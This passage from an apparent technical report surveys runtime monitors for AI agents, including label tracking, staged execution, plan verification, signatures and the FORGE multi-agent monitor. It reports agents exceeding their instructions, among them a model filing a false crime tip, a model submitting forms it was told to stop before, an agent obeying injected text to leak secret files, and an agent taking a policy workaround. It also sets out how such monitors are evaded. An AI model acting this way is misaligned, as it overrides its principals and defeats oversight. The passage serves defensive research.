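The tip was an ordinary request, since anyone may use the form and the model left only the optional name and contact fields blank. The model's instructions, which The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes from Anthropic's report, barred logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was making up example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

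To enforce a rule against false statements, software would have needed to know what happened on that street. A rule about the type of action is much easier to enforce. For example, "During tests, block every form submission to a site that is not on the list of test sites" could have stopped the tip, and a program can apply it by checking the request type and address. However, this rule would also block harmless searches on unlisted sites that use forms for them, and somebody has to maintain the list. The company could instead hold each submission for a person to approve.

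Putting the same rule in the model's instructions would give weaker protection. In another evaluation that Search Engine Journal describes, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it predicted that another confirmation page would follow. A gate that blocks all submissions works even when the model misidentifies the final button.

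## Which violations show only when earlier steps are remembered?

A gate that looks at one request at a time gives the same answer every time it sees the same request. That is a mistake when the harm depends on something the agent did earlier. Sistla and colleagues built Tether, a monitor from Google DeepMind and other groups, to deal with this problem. In their example, an agent may read a company's inventory file and may upload a status report to api.github.com, but it must not send the inventory there. It proposes three commands, which look like this in simplified form:

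```
1. upload report.txt to api.github.com
2. copy servers.csv to report.txt
3. upload report.txt to api.github.com
```

The first command sends a harmless report. The second replaces the report's contents with the inventory, so the third sends the inventory. Commands 1 and 3 are identical, and a Cedar rule checks only the current request, so it has to allow both or block both.

One remedy is to keep a log. Dogwood, Amazon's extension of Cedar, lets a rule refer to past events, for example "block the upload of any file that received a copy of servers.csv in the last 24 hours". This rule stops command 3, but not an upload two days later. It also fails if the inventory passes through a temporary file on its way to the report, because the log shows that the report came from the temporary file. The company needs a second rule for chains of two copies, a third for chains of three, and so on. If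 there are *m* ways to copy a file, chains of up to *k* copies need *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^*k* patterns, or 780 patterns for five ways and up to four copies. The company could instead block the upload of every file written since the agent read the inventory, but this would also block a report copied from a public template.

### Labels and how they combine

Tether puts a label on each file, so it doesn't have to search the log. This technique, called information-flow control, labels data by sensitivity or trust and carries the labels along as the data are copied and combined. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) cites a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning as one of its origins. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps: label data when they arrive, pass the labels on to everything derived from them, and check the labels before each tool call.

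Sistla and colleagues use four levels of sensitivity, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. When two pieces of data are combined, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example, Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive. A second scale runs from Trusted to Untrusted, and the join works on each scale separately:

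(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)

A summary based on the inventory and a stranger's email is therefore both confidential and unreliable.

A label can also be a list of people who may read the data. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent sales figures that only she and Alex may see, and Marco has sent a question about sales. A reply that draws on both emails may go only to people on both lists. Alex is the only one, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without asking. Without this restriction, the agent would have leaked the figures while trying to help, even though no attacker was involved.

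### The three commands, line by line

Tether keeps a label σ(*f*) for every file *f*, and a label *T* for everything the model has read so far. It translates whatever a command does into 11 kinds of action, each with its own effect on the labels. Four of them matter most here:

- Reading *f* changes *T* to *T* ⊔ σ(*f*), because the contents are now in the model's input.
- Writing to *f* changes σ(*f*) to σ(*f*) ⊔ *T*, because the model may be repeating anything it has read.
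- Copying *f* to *g* changes σ(*g*) to σ(*f*), provided that the destination folder adds no restriction of its own. *T* stays the same, because the model hasn't seen the contents.
- Uploading *f* changes no labels, but the rule allows it only if *T* ⊔ σ(*f*) is Public.

The inventory starts as Sensitive and everything else as Public.

| Command | Decision | *T* afterwards | Label of report.txt afterwards |
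|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Public ⊔ Public = Public, so allow | Public | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory to the report | no rule applies, so allow | Public | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive, so block | Public | Sensitive |

One rule is enough for a chain of copies of any length, because each copy takes the label of the file it was copied from. A file's label can also become less restrictive. If the agent overwrites the report with a public template, the report becomes Public again and the agent can upload it.

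However, *T* never falls, so if the agent displays the inventory even once, this rule blocks all its later uploads to the outside site. Security engineers usually add an action that lets somebody lower a label deliberately. Sistla and colleagues left this action out because their policy didn't need it.

### Running a command before deciding on it

To update the labels, the monitor has to know what each command does, and the command's text may not show this. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only old build files, while in another it deletes the source code and its history, because its effect depends on a file that the command doesn't mention.

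Tether therefore runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. It places a disposable layer over the real file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go to a scratch directory.
2. It records the command's system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. It translates these records into actions such as "copy" and "upload".
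4. The monitor checks the actions against the policy.
5. If the policy permits them all, Tether commits the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer and drops any request it is still holding.

The translation is deliberately cautious. If a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes that data went from the first to the second, even if the two are unrelated.

Wu and colleagues use the same kind of staging in a system called Caper, but a language model judges the effects instead of a fixed policy. They built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a harmful tool. Each has a safe twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. The same model did very differently depending on what it could see:

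| What the model sees | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A model that only predicts a command's effects can prevent harm by blocking anything that looks risky, but then it also blocks most safe commands. Staging adds about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, while the model typically takes about 3 seconds to decide.

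Staging works only for effects that software can undo. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which shows an agent its file changes after each command and lets it reverse them. On 682 coding tasks, 21.2% of runs with YoloFS ended in harm, no better than the 19.7% without any approval step. Reversing file changes can't retrieve a password that has already left the machine. Caper, which cuts off the network while a command runs, had a harm rate of 6.7%.

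*Cordon* (2026) stages a whole task and holds its effects on the outside world until the system commits or cancels everything together. The invoice company could use this for changes to its own records. It could also delay a payment until the end of the task, but it couldn't take the money back once sent.

### What Tether's proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean 4, a programming language whose small core program checks mathematical proofs. They proved general facts about the policy language, for example that adding a permissive rule never overrides an existing rule's denial. For the 24-rule policy in their tests, they also proved seven properties that hold for every starting state and every permitted sequence of actions, however long. A language model helped write these proofs, but this doesn't weaken them, because Lean checks each step.

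One property is that Secret data never enter the model's input if none were there at the start. To prove this, suppose that *T* is at most Sensitive before an action. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise *T*, and the rules permit either one only if the source's label is at most Sensitive. The join of two labels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive, so *T* is still at most Sensitive after the action. The same argument applies to each later action, so *T* stays at most Sensitive after any number of permitted actions.

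This proof covers labels and abstract actions. It assumes the operating system, the tracing software, the proxy and the translation into actions work correctly. If the translation misses a copy, the new file keeps the label Public and the agent can upload it without breaking any proven rule. The proof also takes the starting labels as given, so somebody has to mark the inventory as Sensitive beforehand.

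Sistla and colleagues tested the translation instead of proving it correct. They ran randomly generated file operations with known answers, and they had an agent try to defeat the monitor on ten tasks. The agent exposed gaps, and its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether. That is encouraging, but ten tasks can't rule out remaining gaps.

### Runs in and out of scope

To measure Tether's error rates, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, one for system administration and one for software engineering:

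| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

For comparison, Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to judge each command, caught 86.9% of the harmful runs on the first benchmark and 97.9% on the second. The researchers also tested Auto Mode with Tether's policy given to it in writing. It then blocked only 1.7% of the harmless runs on LinuxArena, fewer than Tether did, but still missed two harmful ones.

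Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files and 7 were connections to undeclared sites. A user might well want to know about these 57. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens the secret files along with the rest. Tether detects that the program read the secret files but can't detect that it didn't use their contents.

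The false-alarm rates are probably lower than a company would see at first with a newly written policy. Sistla and colleagues developed their policy by trying drafts on benchmark runs and repairing the rules that blocked too much, and they set the labels and permitted sites for each task from its description.

More seriously, the 100% covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. The researchers first excluded runs they could not replay. Of the replayable runs outside the tested set, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgment about content. For example, an agent might add a deliberate flaw to source code that it has permission to edit. The edit moves no secret data and touches no protected file, so a rule about data flow cannot distinguish it from an ordinary edit.

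Another 36.3% and 71.5% involved background processes or databases. Tether can't follow data through these, but it can detect and block them outright, which would also stop legitimate work that needs a database. Sistla and colleagues give only percentages for the excluded runs, so readers can't calculate what share of all harmful runs Tether would have stopped.

### When labels spread to everything

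Information-flow control is hard to apply to language models because software can't determine exactly which inputs influenced an output. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, warns that simple trusted and untrusted labels therefore spread to almost everything.

At the invoice company, the reader agent is labeled Untrusted once it opens an email from outside. The same label then passes to its summary, the planner that reads the summary, and the payment order. Microsoft suggests that untrusted data must never influence a consequential action. This policy would stop prompt injection, but also stop the company from paying any invoice that arrives by email.

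The company could label individual arguments instead, and let an untrusted email prompt a payment as long as the account number and amount come from trusted records. An attacker could still affect which supplier gets paid and when. Or the gate could request the owner's approval whenever the labels don't permit a payment. Microsoft's example policy does this when a message would reveal data to new readers.

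Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the main model. Microsoft's Agent Framework can store such text in variables, and a separate, quarantined model extracts the details that the main model needs. Microsoft has also added experimental label tracking to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, although it doesn't yet cover all tools. This work builds on *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues), which identifies the kinds of property that label tracking can enforce. In a system with several agents, the labels must also stay with the data as it passes from one agent to another. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of causes and effects to track this, because a simple message history doesn't capture it.

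*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool meant to remove the unnecessary labels. The tool estimates which inputs a model used by examining its attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the text draws on earlier parts. In calls from open-source programs, 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. When set to miss about 1% of the real flows, the tool removed 43.9–65.6% of the false ones, depending on the model, and took at most 0.2 seconds per call. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the policy.

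The drawback is that an exact check becomes a probabilistic one. The 1% is an average over calls that resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker has good reason to look for calls that don't. Xu and colleagues also proved that weak attention to an input doesn't guarantee that the input had no influence. The tool is therefore better suited to reducing nuisance alarms than to protecting a bank account.

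### What the record has to contain

Labels keep track of where data have been, but some rules concern events, such as "no deletion without an earlier approval". Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested such rules on recorded runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. They wrote five rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Each has the form

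risky(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*)

where ◆ means "at some earlier point". The risky actions are deletions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices.

The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, too many for automatic blocking. The software that checked the rules did not cause these errors, since four monitors gave identical results on STAC and one of them uses a formally verified algorithm.

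AgentDojo's recordings can't test whether an agent waits for approval, because each run contains a single user message and the user never gets a chance to approve anything. Without recorded approvals, the rule "no payment without approval" becomes "no payment", which a list of forbidden words could enforce just as well. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. Neither benchmark records the time of each call, so neither can be used to test a daily spending limit. Some other recordings of agents do include approvals. In τ-bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, 52.5% of runs contain an explicit approval before the agent changes anything.

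Kekatos and colleagues had more success with a rule that used information the recordings did contain. They compare two banking runs that make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the harmless run, the recipient's account number appears among the past transactions, while in the attack it appears only in an email. A rule that flags every payment raised false alarms on 11 of 25 harmless banking runs. Flagging only payments to accounts not seen in earlier account data reduced that to 6, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The narrower rule would also flag the first payment to every new supplier, though a cautious company might want that.

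An attacker can also tamper with the record of earlier steps. When the researchers planted one line of text that the monitor treated as account data, the rule accepted 94% of the banking payments it had previously flagged. They fixed this by counting an account number as known only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line then had no effect, and the detection and false-alarm rates did not change, so a test without an attacker would have shown no difference between the two versions.

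Kekatos and colleagues recommend recording twelve facts about each call, including its time, the source of the data, any approval, and the state of the system before and after. The invoice company's software runs the calls, so it can record most of this with little effort. To record approvals, the company also has to give the owner a chance to approve or refuse.

### Checking the plan before the first call

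Some rules require an agent to do something later. One benchmark policy says that after writing a file, the agent must read it back to check it. A gate can't enforce this by blocking calls, because the violation is a call the agent never makes. A gate can also stop an agent halfway through a task, when its earlier steps have left it no good way to continue.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, deal with both problems by verifying a plan before the agent calls any tool. A model first translates the written policy into logical formulas, which people check and correct. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. Each task then goes through four steps:

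1. A model writes a plan in the form of a flowchart, with tool calls and branches that depend on their results.
2. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks every path through the plan. Each call must meet its tool's requirements, the plan must not get stuck, and every path must satisfy the formulas.
3. If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.
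4. A model carries out the plan. A monitor adds each proposed call to the list of calls made so far and blocks it if the extended list would break a formula.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The airline's policy says that the agent must first confirm that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. In logic, this becomes

∀*c* ∈ Cancel ∃*d* ∈ NotFlown: *d* comes before *c*, *d* and *c* concern the same reservation, and *d* returned "true"

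In a model's first plan, the agent looks up the reservation, checks whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels if so. Dafny rejects the plan because it has a path that reaches the cancellation without first checking for flown segments, and the model has to add that check. The monitor would have caught the same mistake, but only when the agent tried to cancel. The monitor is still necessary because the model that carries out the plan may depart from it.

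He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and found no violations at all. With Claude Opus 4.6, the results were:

| Benchmark | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without violations, no guardrail | Completed without violations, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (43 tasks) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

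The gains on the airline and retail tasks were large. On Toolathlon, which involves long jobs with files and documents, the agent completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it, although it followed the rules in more of them.

The perfect compliance score is less surprising than it looks, because the same formulas determine both what the monitor blocks and what counts as a violation. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas while auditing the results.

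It is hard to tell how much the verified plans contribute. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, there were 13 violations with an unverified plan and 10 with a verified one. When the researchers added the monitor, violations fell to zero and the success rate rose from 50% to 60%. They did not test the monitor without a plan. AgentSpec, using a translation of the same rules, reached a 50% success rate. In five repeated runs with only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The case for planning is much stronger with Opus, where the best rival on the airline tasks reached 56%.

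Planning also costs money. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 using Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail, because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer says something. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria reduced the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

A formula can miss a violation even when it checks the complete history. In one run without a guardrail, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the airline lets customers cancel business-class bookings. The upgrade is a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, according to He and colleagues. But their formula for this rule requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class, so an agent that looked up the reservation again after the upgrade would satisfy it. To catch this workaround, the formula would have to require that the booking was in business class before the agent changed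 it.

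## What can be established about a message from another language model?

In the invoice example, the planner sends the payer a message ordering it to pay the paper supplier 6,000 euros. The message may carry injected instructions from an email. Before the payer reads it, the company's software can try to find out who sent the message, on whose authority, which model wrote it, what kinds of content it can hold, and what the planner had read before writing it. The software can identify the sender and the authority exactly and with little work. The other answers take more work or depend on more assumptions.

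### Signatures

To sign the message, the planner's software puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, because the signature check fails if a single character differs. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely when the text changes, and combines the hash with the planner's secret key to produce the signature. The payer's software recomputes the hash from the message it received and checks the signature with the planner's public key.

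The models play no part in this, and they shouldn't be able to read the key, since a hidden instruction could get a model to reveal it. So, strictly speaking, the signature identifies the software that holds the planner's key, and that software signs whatever the planner writes.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a message is new. An attacker who copied yesterday's payment order could send it again today with its signature intact. The usual defence is to include a unique number and an expiry time in the signed text. The payer's software can then reject any order that has expired or repeats an earlier order's number.

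### A new token at each hop

The signature shows that the planner sent the order, but not that the owner allowed the planner to order payments. Software usually shows such permission with a token, a signed statement of what its holder may do and until when. In the simplest arrangement, the planner forwards the owner's token to the payer, which shows it to the bank. But then every agent in the chain can use every right in the token, and so can anyone who steals it from one of them.

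Token exchange avoids this. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, the internet standard for it, describe how a program can trade the token it received for a narrower one. For the payer, it would work like this:

1. The payer's software contacts the company's authorisation server. It sends the token that came with the planner's message and proof of the payer's own identity, and names the bank as the place where it wants to use the new token.
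2. The server checks both and consults its rules on who may act for the owner.
3. The server issues a token that is meant only for the bank, covers only payments and expires soon. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.
4. The bank checks the token's signature, expiry time, intended recipient and permissions.

Leaving out the expiry time, the new token might contain this:

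```
{
  "sub": "owner",
  "aud": "bank",
  "scope": "pay",
  "act": { "sub": "payer", "act": { "sub": "planner" } }
}
```

The top-level `sub` is the person whose rights apply. The `act` entry names the agent using those rights, with the earlier agent nested inside it. This is called delegation, because the payer acts for the owner but keeps its own identity. If the server leaves out `act`, the payer impersonates the owner, and the bank can't tell the two apart. The bank's log then shows a payment by the owner, and a limit of 5,000 euros for agents wouldn't stop this payment of 6,000.

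Even with delegation, the standard forbids using the earlier actors listed in the token to make access decisions. The bank can see that the planner was involved, but it can't refuse the payment for that reason and still comply. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the owner cancels the planner's token, the payer's token will normally keep working until it expires, which is a good reason to keep lifetimes short.

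McGuinness (2026) points out in the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards define no consistent way to record who acts for whom across different kinds of token, which is a further problem for companies that use several.

### What Agent2Agent signs

The invoice company runs all three agents, so it can choose its own message format. Agents from different companies need a common format, and the open protocol Agent2Agent (A2A) provides one. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate.

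Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes two attacks that use these cards. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that other agents send their work to the attacker. An attacker can also hide instructions in the card's descriptions and examples, which go into the other agent's model as text. Version 1.0 of the protocol specifies how to sign a card and check the signature. A signature defeats the first attack, provided the other agent's software checks it and knows whose key to expect. It doesn't help if the owner of a malicious agent signs a card that contains hidden instructions. Ghumare stresses that a signature protects the card's integrity, and that each company must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

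The protocol protects messages differently. Red Hat (2025) explains in a guide to an earlier version that an agent puts its credentials in the header of the web request, not in the message. The example requests in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* for version 1.0 still put them there. A request to send a message has four fields, for a routing identifier, the message, settings and free-form metadata, none of which is reserved for a signature.

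The receiving server can therefore identify who connected to it. It must reject invalid credentials and, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), check the caller's permissions on every operation. But once software has stored the message or forwarded it without the header, a later reader probably has no standard way to prove who wrote it. Two companies could agree to put a signature in the metadata, but they would have to define the format themselves.

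An A2A agent can pause a task to ask for a credential or a person's approval, and the request can travel back through a chain of agents. Ghumare explains that the credential should be sent through a separate channel, not in the agents' messages, because every agent in the chain can read the messages it passes on.

### Which model wrote the message?

If another company runs the planner, the invoice company may want evidence that the message came from the model it is paying for. The planner's operator could save money by using a cheaper model, or could insert its own text into the output.

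Hardware attestation is one source of evidence. Liu and colleagues mention the special processors it relies on, which isolate a running model from the rest of the machine. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each processor. When the planner's server starts, it records hashes of the software and model files it loads. The payer's software sends the server a fresh random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old answer, and the processor signs that number together with the hashes. The payer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved model. This assumes that the processor keeps its key secret even from the operator, who has physical access to the machine. The hashes cover only what the server loaded, not the emails the planner reads afterwards.

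The other approach is to run part of the computation again. With the same prompt, settings, random seed, software and hardware, a copy of the model should produce the same tokens, even if it starts partway through the answer. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) uses this to check an output without regenerating all of it. To check the last 50 tokens of a 792-token answer, a validator gives an identical copy of the model the prompt and the first 742 tokens, has it generate 50 more, and compares them with the original 50. With Llama 3, generating the full answer took 32.13 seconds and this check took 2.59 seconds, but checking the last 400 tokens took 19.85 seconds.

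A validator that doesn't know where somebody tampered with the output has to choose segments at random. Suppose the output has *k* segments, of which *f* are altered, and each of *q* validators checks *r* segments. The chance that at least one of them finds an alteration is

P(detect) = 1 − [C(*k* − *f*, *r*) / C(*k*, *r*)]^*q*

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. The fraction in brackets is the chance that one validator picks only untouched segments. With 20 segments, 2 of them altered, and ten validators checking one segment each, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If each validator checks two segments, it rises to 88%.

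These figures are less favourable for a payment order, where a fraudster may need to alter only one segment. Ten validators checking two segments each would catch the change 65% of the time. They would regenerate 20 segments in total, as many as the whole output contains, so a single validator could check every segment with about the same work. Random sampling makes more sense when nobody trusts any one validator, or when the threat is an operator swapping in a cheaper model, which alters nearly every segment.

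Chong and colleagues tested the formula by simulating the random choice of segments, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often an honest output would fail to match. When they generated an answer on one model of graphics processor and checked it on another, the check failed because tiny rounding differences had changed the output. The validator also needs its own copy of the model and the complete prompt, including any confidential emails. If only the developer can run a model, only the developer can do the checking. Chong and colleagues chose this method because they think cryptographic proofs like zkGPT's require too much computation for large models with current techniques.

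### Genuine messages with injected content

Suppose hidden text in an email leads the reader, and then the planner, to order a payment to the wrong supplier. The table shows how each check, used alone, would handle this problem and three others.

| Problem | Signature | Attestation | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes the amount on the way | caught | missed | caught if the rerun covers the changed part |
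| The operator uses a cheaper model | missed | caught | very likely caught |
| The planner follows a hidden instruction | missed | missed | missed |
| The planner misreads the purchase order | missed | missed | missed |

The rerun misses the hidden instruction, as a zkGPT proof would, because the model really did compute the bad order. Cakar and Kristensson (2026) point out more generally in *The Argument is the Explanation* that cryptographic methods don't verify whether an agent's reasoning is correct. A signature could even do some harm if the payer is set up to trust signed orders from the planner more than a stranger's email.

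Written warnings are weak protection for the first agent that reads text containing injected instructions. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running GPT-4.1-mini a document with hidden instructions to send secret files to an outsider. The agent had been instructed not to leak data, but it sent the files in all five trials. That test involved a single agent, but an injection can spread much further when agents pass content on, as in the experiment in which one doctored image subverted more than a million agents.

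How far an injected message spreads depends on how many other agents each subverted agent subverts. Suppose each one writes to five others, and each of those has a 30% chance of obeying. Each subverted agent then subverts 1.5 others on average, and starting from one agent, the tenth round alone adds about 58 (1.5^10). A check that catches half of the injected messages would lower the average to 0.75, and the spread would die out. An imperfect check can therefore stop an injection from spreading widely, even though it can't guarantee protection for any particular agent. This calculation assumes that the check's misses are independent, which they probably aren't if the injection uses the same wording each time.

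### Replacing sentences with fields

The company can also keep instructions out of a message by leaving no room for them. Left to itself, the planner might write:

> Please pay the paper supplier 6,000 euros for purchase order 2207. Two boxes were missing, so keep back 300 euros if their credit note hasn't arrived by Friday.

The company's software could instead require a form with typed fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value:

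```
{"action": "pay", "supplier": "S-0112", "amount": 6000, "order": 2207}
```

A schema check can now cover the whole message. No field can hold a sentence, so hidden instructions from the email can't reach the payer as text. The payer no longer has to be a language model, since a few lines of ordinary code can turn this form into a call to pay().

A prompt-injected planner can still fill in the wrong supplier or amount. But the attacker can now use only a limited set of values, which the gate in front of pay() can check against the company's records.

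The form omits the 300 euros. The company could add fields for an amount to hold back and a date, but eventually a case won't fit those fields either. A notes field could cover such cases, but a payer that reads the notes is open to injection again. A safer compromise is to show the notes to a person but not to the payer.

The sender and receiver also need to agree on what each field means. Declaring a field as a number doesn't settle whether a price of 6,000 euros includes tax. A company can document this for its own agents, but the A2A protocol gives little help between companies. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, explains that the parts of a message can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data, so the protocol allows typed messages but doesn't require them. According to Ghumare, an agent's card describes its skills only through names, tags and examples, so another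 agent still needs a model or its own table to work out which skill fits a task.

### Following influence across agents

Many messages will still contain free text, so it helps to know what their author had read. Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE that records this across several agents. It keeps a graph in which every message, tool call and tool result is a point, with an arrow to each later event that it may have influenced. When a model writes something, FORGE draws arrows to it from everything in the model's input. When one agent's message reaches another, the path continues into the second agent. For the invoice, one path through the graph is

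email → reader's summary → planner's order → payer's call to pay()

Two more arrows run from the supplier record and the purchase order to the planner's order. If the agents are handling another invoice at the same time, its events lie on separate paths, as long as no model has both invoices in its input. A log sorted by time would mix the two invoices' events.

The company writes its policy in Datalog, a database language in which a rule can refer to its own conclusions. In plain words, the rules for payments might be:

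```
FromEmail(e)  if  e is an email from outside
FromEmail(e)  if  e depends on d, and FromEmail(d)
Deny(a)       if  a is a payment, and FromEmail(a), and not Backed(a)
Backed(a)     if  a purchase order for the same supplier and amount
                  lies on a path to a
```

The payer proposes to pay 6,000 euros. The first rule marks the email, and the second carries the mark along the path to the payment, so FORGE's decision takes the email into account even though the payer never saw it. The purchase order for 6,000 euros is also on a path to the payment, so FORGE lets the payment through. If a hidden instruction had changed the amount to 9,000, no purchase order would match and FORGE would block the call. Without the last condition, the rules would block payment of every invoice that arrives by email, a familiar problem with labels that spread to everything.

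FORGE draws an arrow wherever there may have been influence, so some arrows are wrong. Palumbo and colleagues regard this as cautious, because extra arrows lead to extra blocking. That is true of a rule like the one for `FromEmail`, but when a rule requires a purchase order or an approval, an extra arrow can allow an action that should be blocked. Suppose the planner's input still contains the owner's approval of a different invoice. FORGE then draws an arrow from that approval to the new order, which satisfies any rule that requires only an approval somewhere upstream. `Backed` therefore has to compare the supplier and the amount.

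Datalog always reaches a single verdict from a finite set of facts, so FORGE can guarantee that an action the policy denies will not run. This guarantee depends on complete mediation and correct records. If agent code opens a network connection without using a library that FORGE monitors, FORGE neither records nor checks the connection. FORGE verifies identities itself instead of relying on what agents claim, so a subverted agent can't pose as another one. It also waits to make each decision until the record of everything upstream is complete.

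### How well FORGE worked

The test with several agents used MALADE, a system that looks for evidence linking drugs to health problems. In each new session, its agents need a supervisor's approval before they query US Food and Drug Administration drug labels. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 queries without approval. With FORGE they made none, because it blocked 40 attempts and the agents then asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE. With FORGE, the average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the cost from $0.059 to $0.071. The trials show that FORGE can enforce a procedure across agents, but nobody was attacking these agents, so the trials don't show that it can contain an injection that spreads between them.

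The tests with attacks used one agent at a time. In the trials with the secret files, FORGE stopped every leak under each of the three configurations tested, and the agent still completed all its legitimate tasks. AgentDojo was a larger test, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, each repeated five times on GPT-4o. All the setups in this table also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence in its own right:

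| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, no consequential action after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, rules on where each argument came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Rules about individual arguments are the better way to use FORGE, since they allow nearly twice as many tasks for almost the same security. Choosing between these rules and the much simpler tool selection is harder, because tool selection lets through more than three times as many attacks but completes 11 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. The 0.9% attack success rate fell to 0.2% when the researchers excluded attacks in which FORGE had blocked every harmful call. The remaining attacks changed only the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this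 test.

On a customer-service benchmark with 32 agents running at once, the monitor typically took 0.19 milliseconds to reach a decision. Most of the extra time in the other tests came from agents responding to a blocked call.

### A gateway that reads the replies

FORGE can also act as a gateway that checks the text of messages before delivery. Palumbo and colleagues tried this on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves several people through different messaging apps. Normally all the conversations share one memory, so something Alex says in private can come up when Alex's manager asks a question. The researchers split the assistant into four agents with separate memories, for Alex's private life, the manager, the project team and an outside client. Each agent could potentially question the other three, but the researchers permitted only 4 of these 12 routes. FORGE checks both the questions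 and the replies.

In the FORGE example, the manager's agent asks whether Alex is free this week. FORGE uses an exact rule to confirm that the manager's agent may question the private agent. The private agent's first reply mentions doctor's appointments, a dinner with parents and stress over a failed client pitch. Another rule forbids giving reasons for being unavailable, but no exact test can decide whether a sentence contains a reason, so FORGE uses a judge model to check. The judge model finds the reasons and FORGE blocks the reply. A model then rewrites it, and the new version gives only days and times.

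The model that rewrites the reply receives the rejected text and a description of the violation, but not Alex's other conversations, so it can't reveal anything further from them. But the rejected text mentions the doctor, and if the rewrite repeats this, Alex's privacy depends on the judge model catching it again. Palumbo and colleagues describe example runs but give no error rates, and they acknowledge that a single miss would breach privacy. For a question this simple, typed fields that allow only days and times would avoid the risk, because the private agent would have nowhere to mention a doctor.

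## Which rules can a check enforce without error?

Better rules or better records would have prevented many of the misses and false blocks described so far. But no gate can enforce every rule without error, and computer scientists have known since 2000 roughly which ones a gate can.

### Bad prefixes

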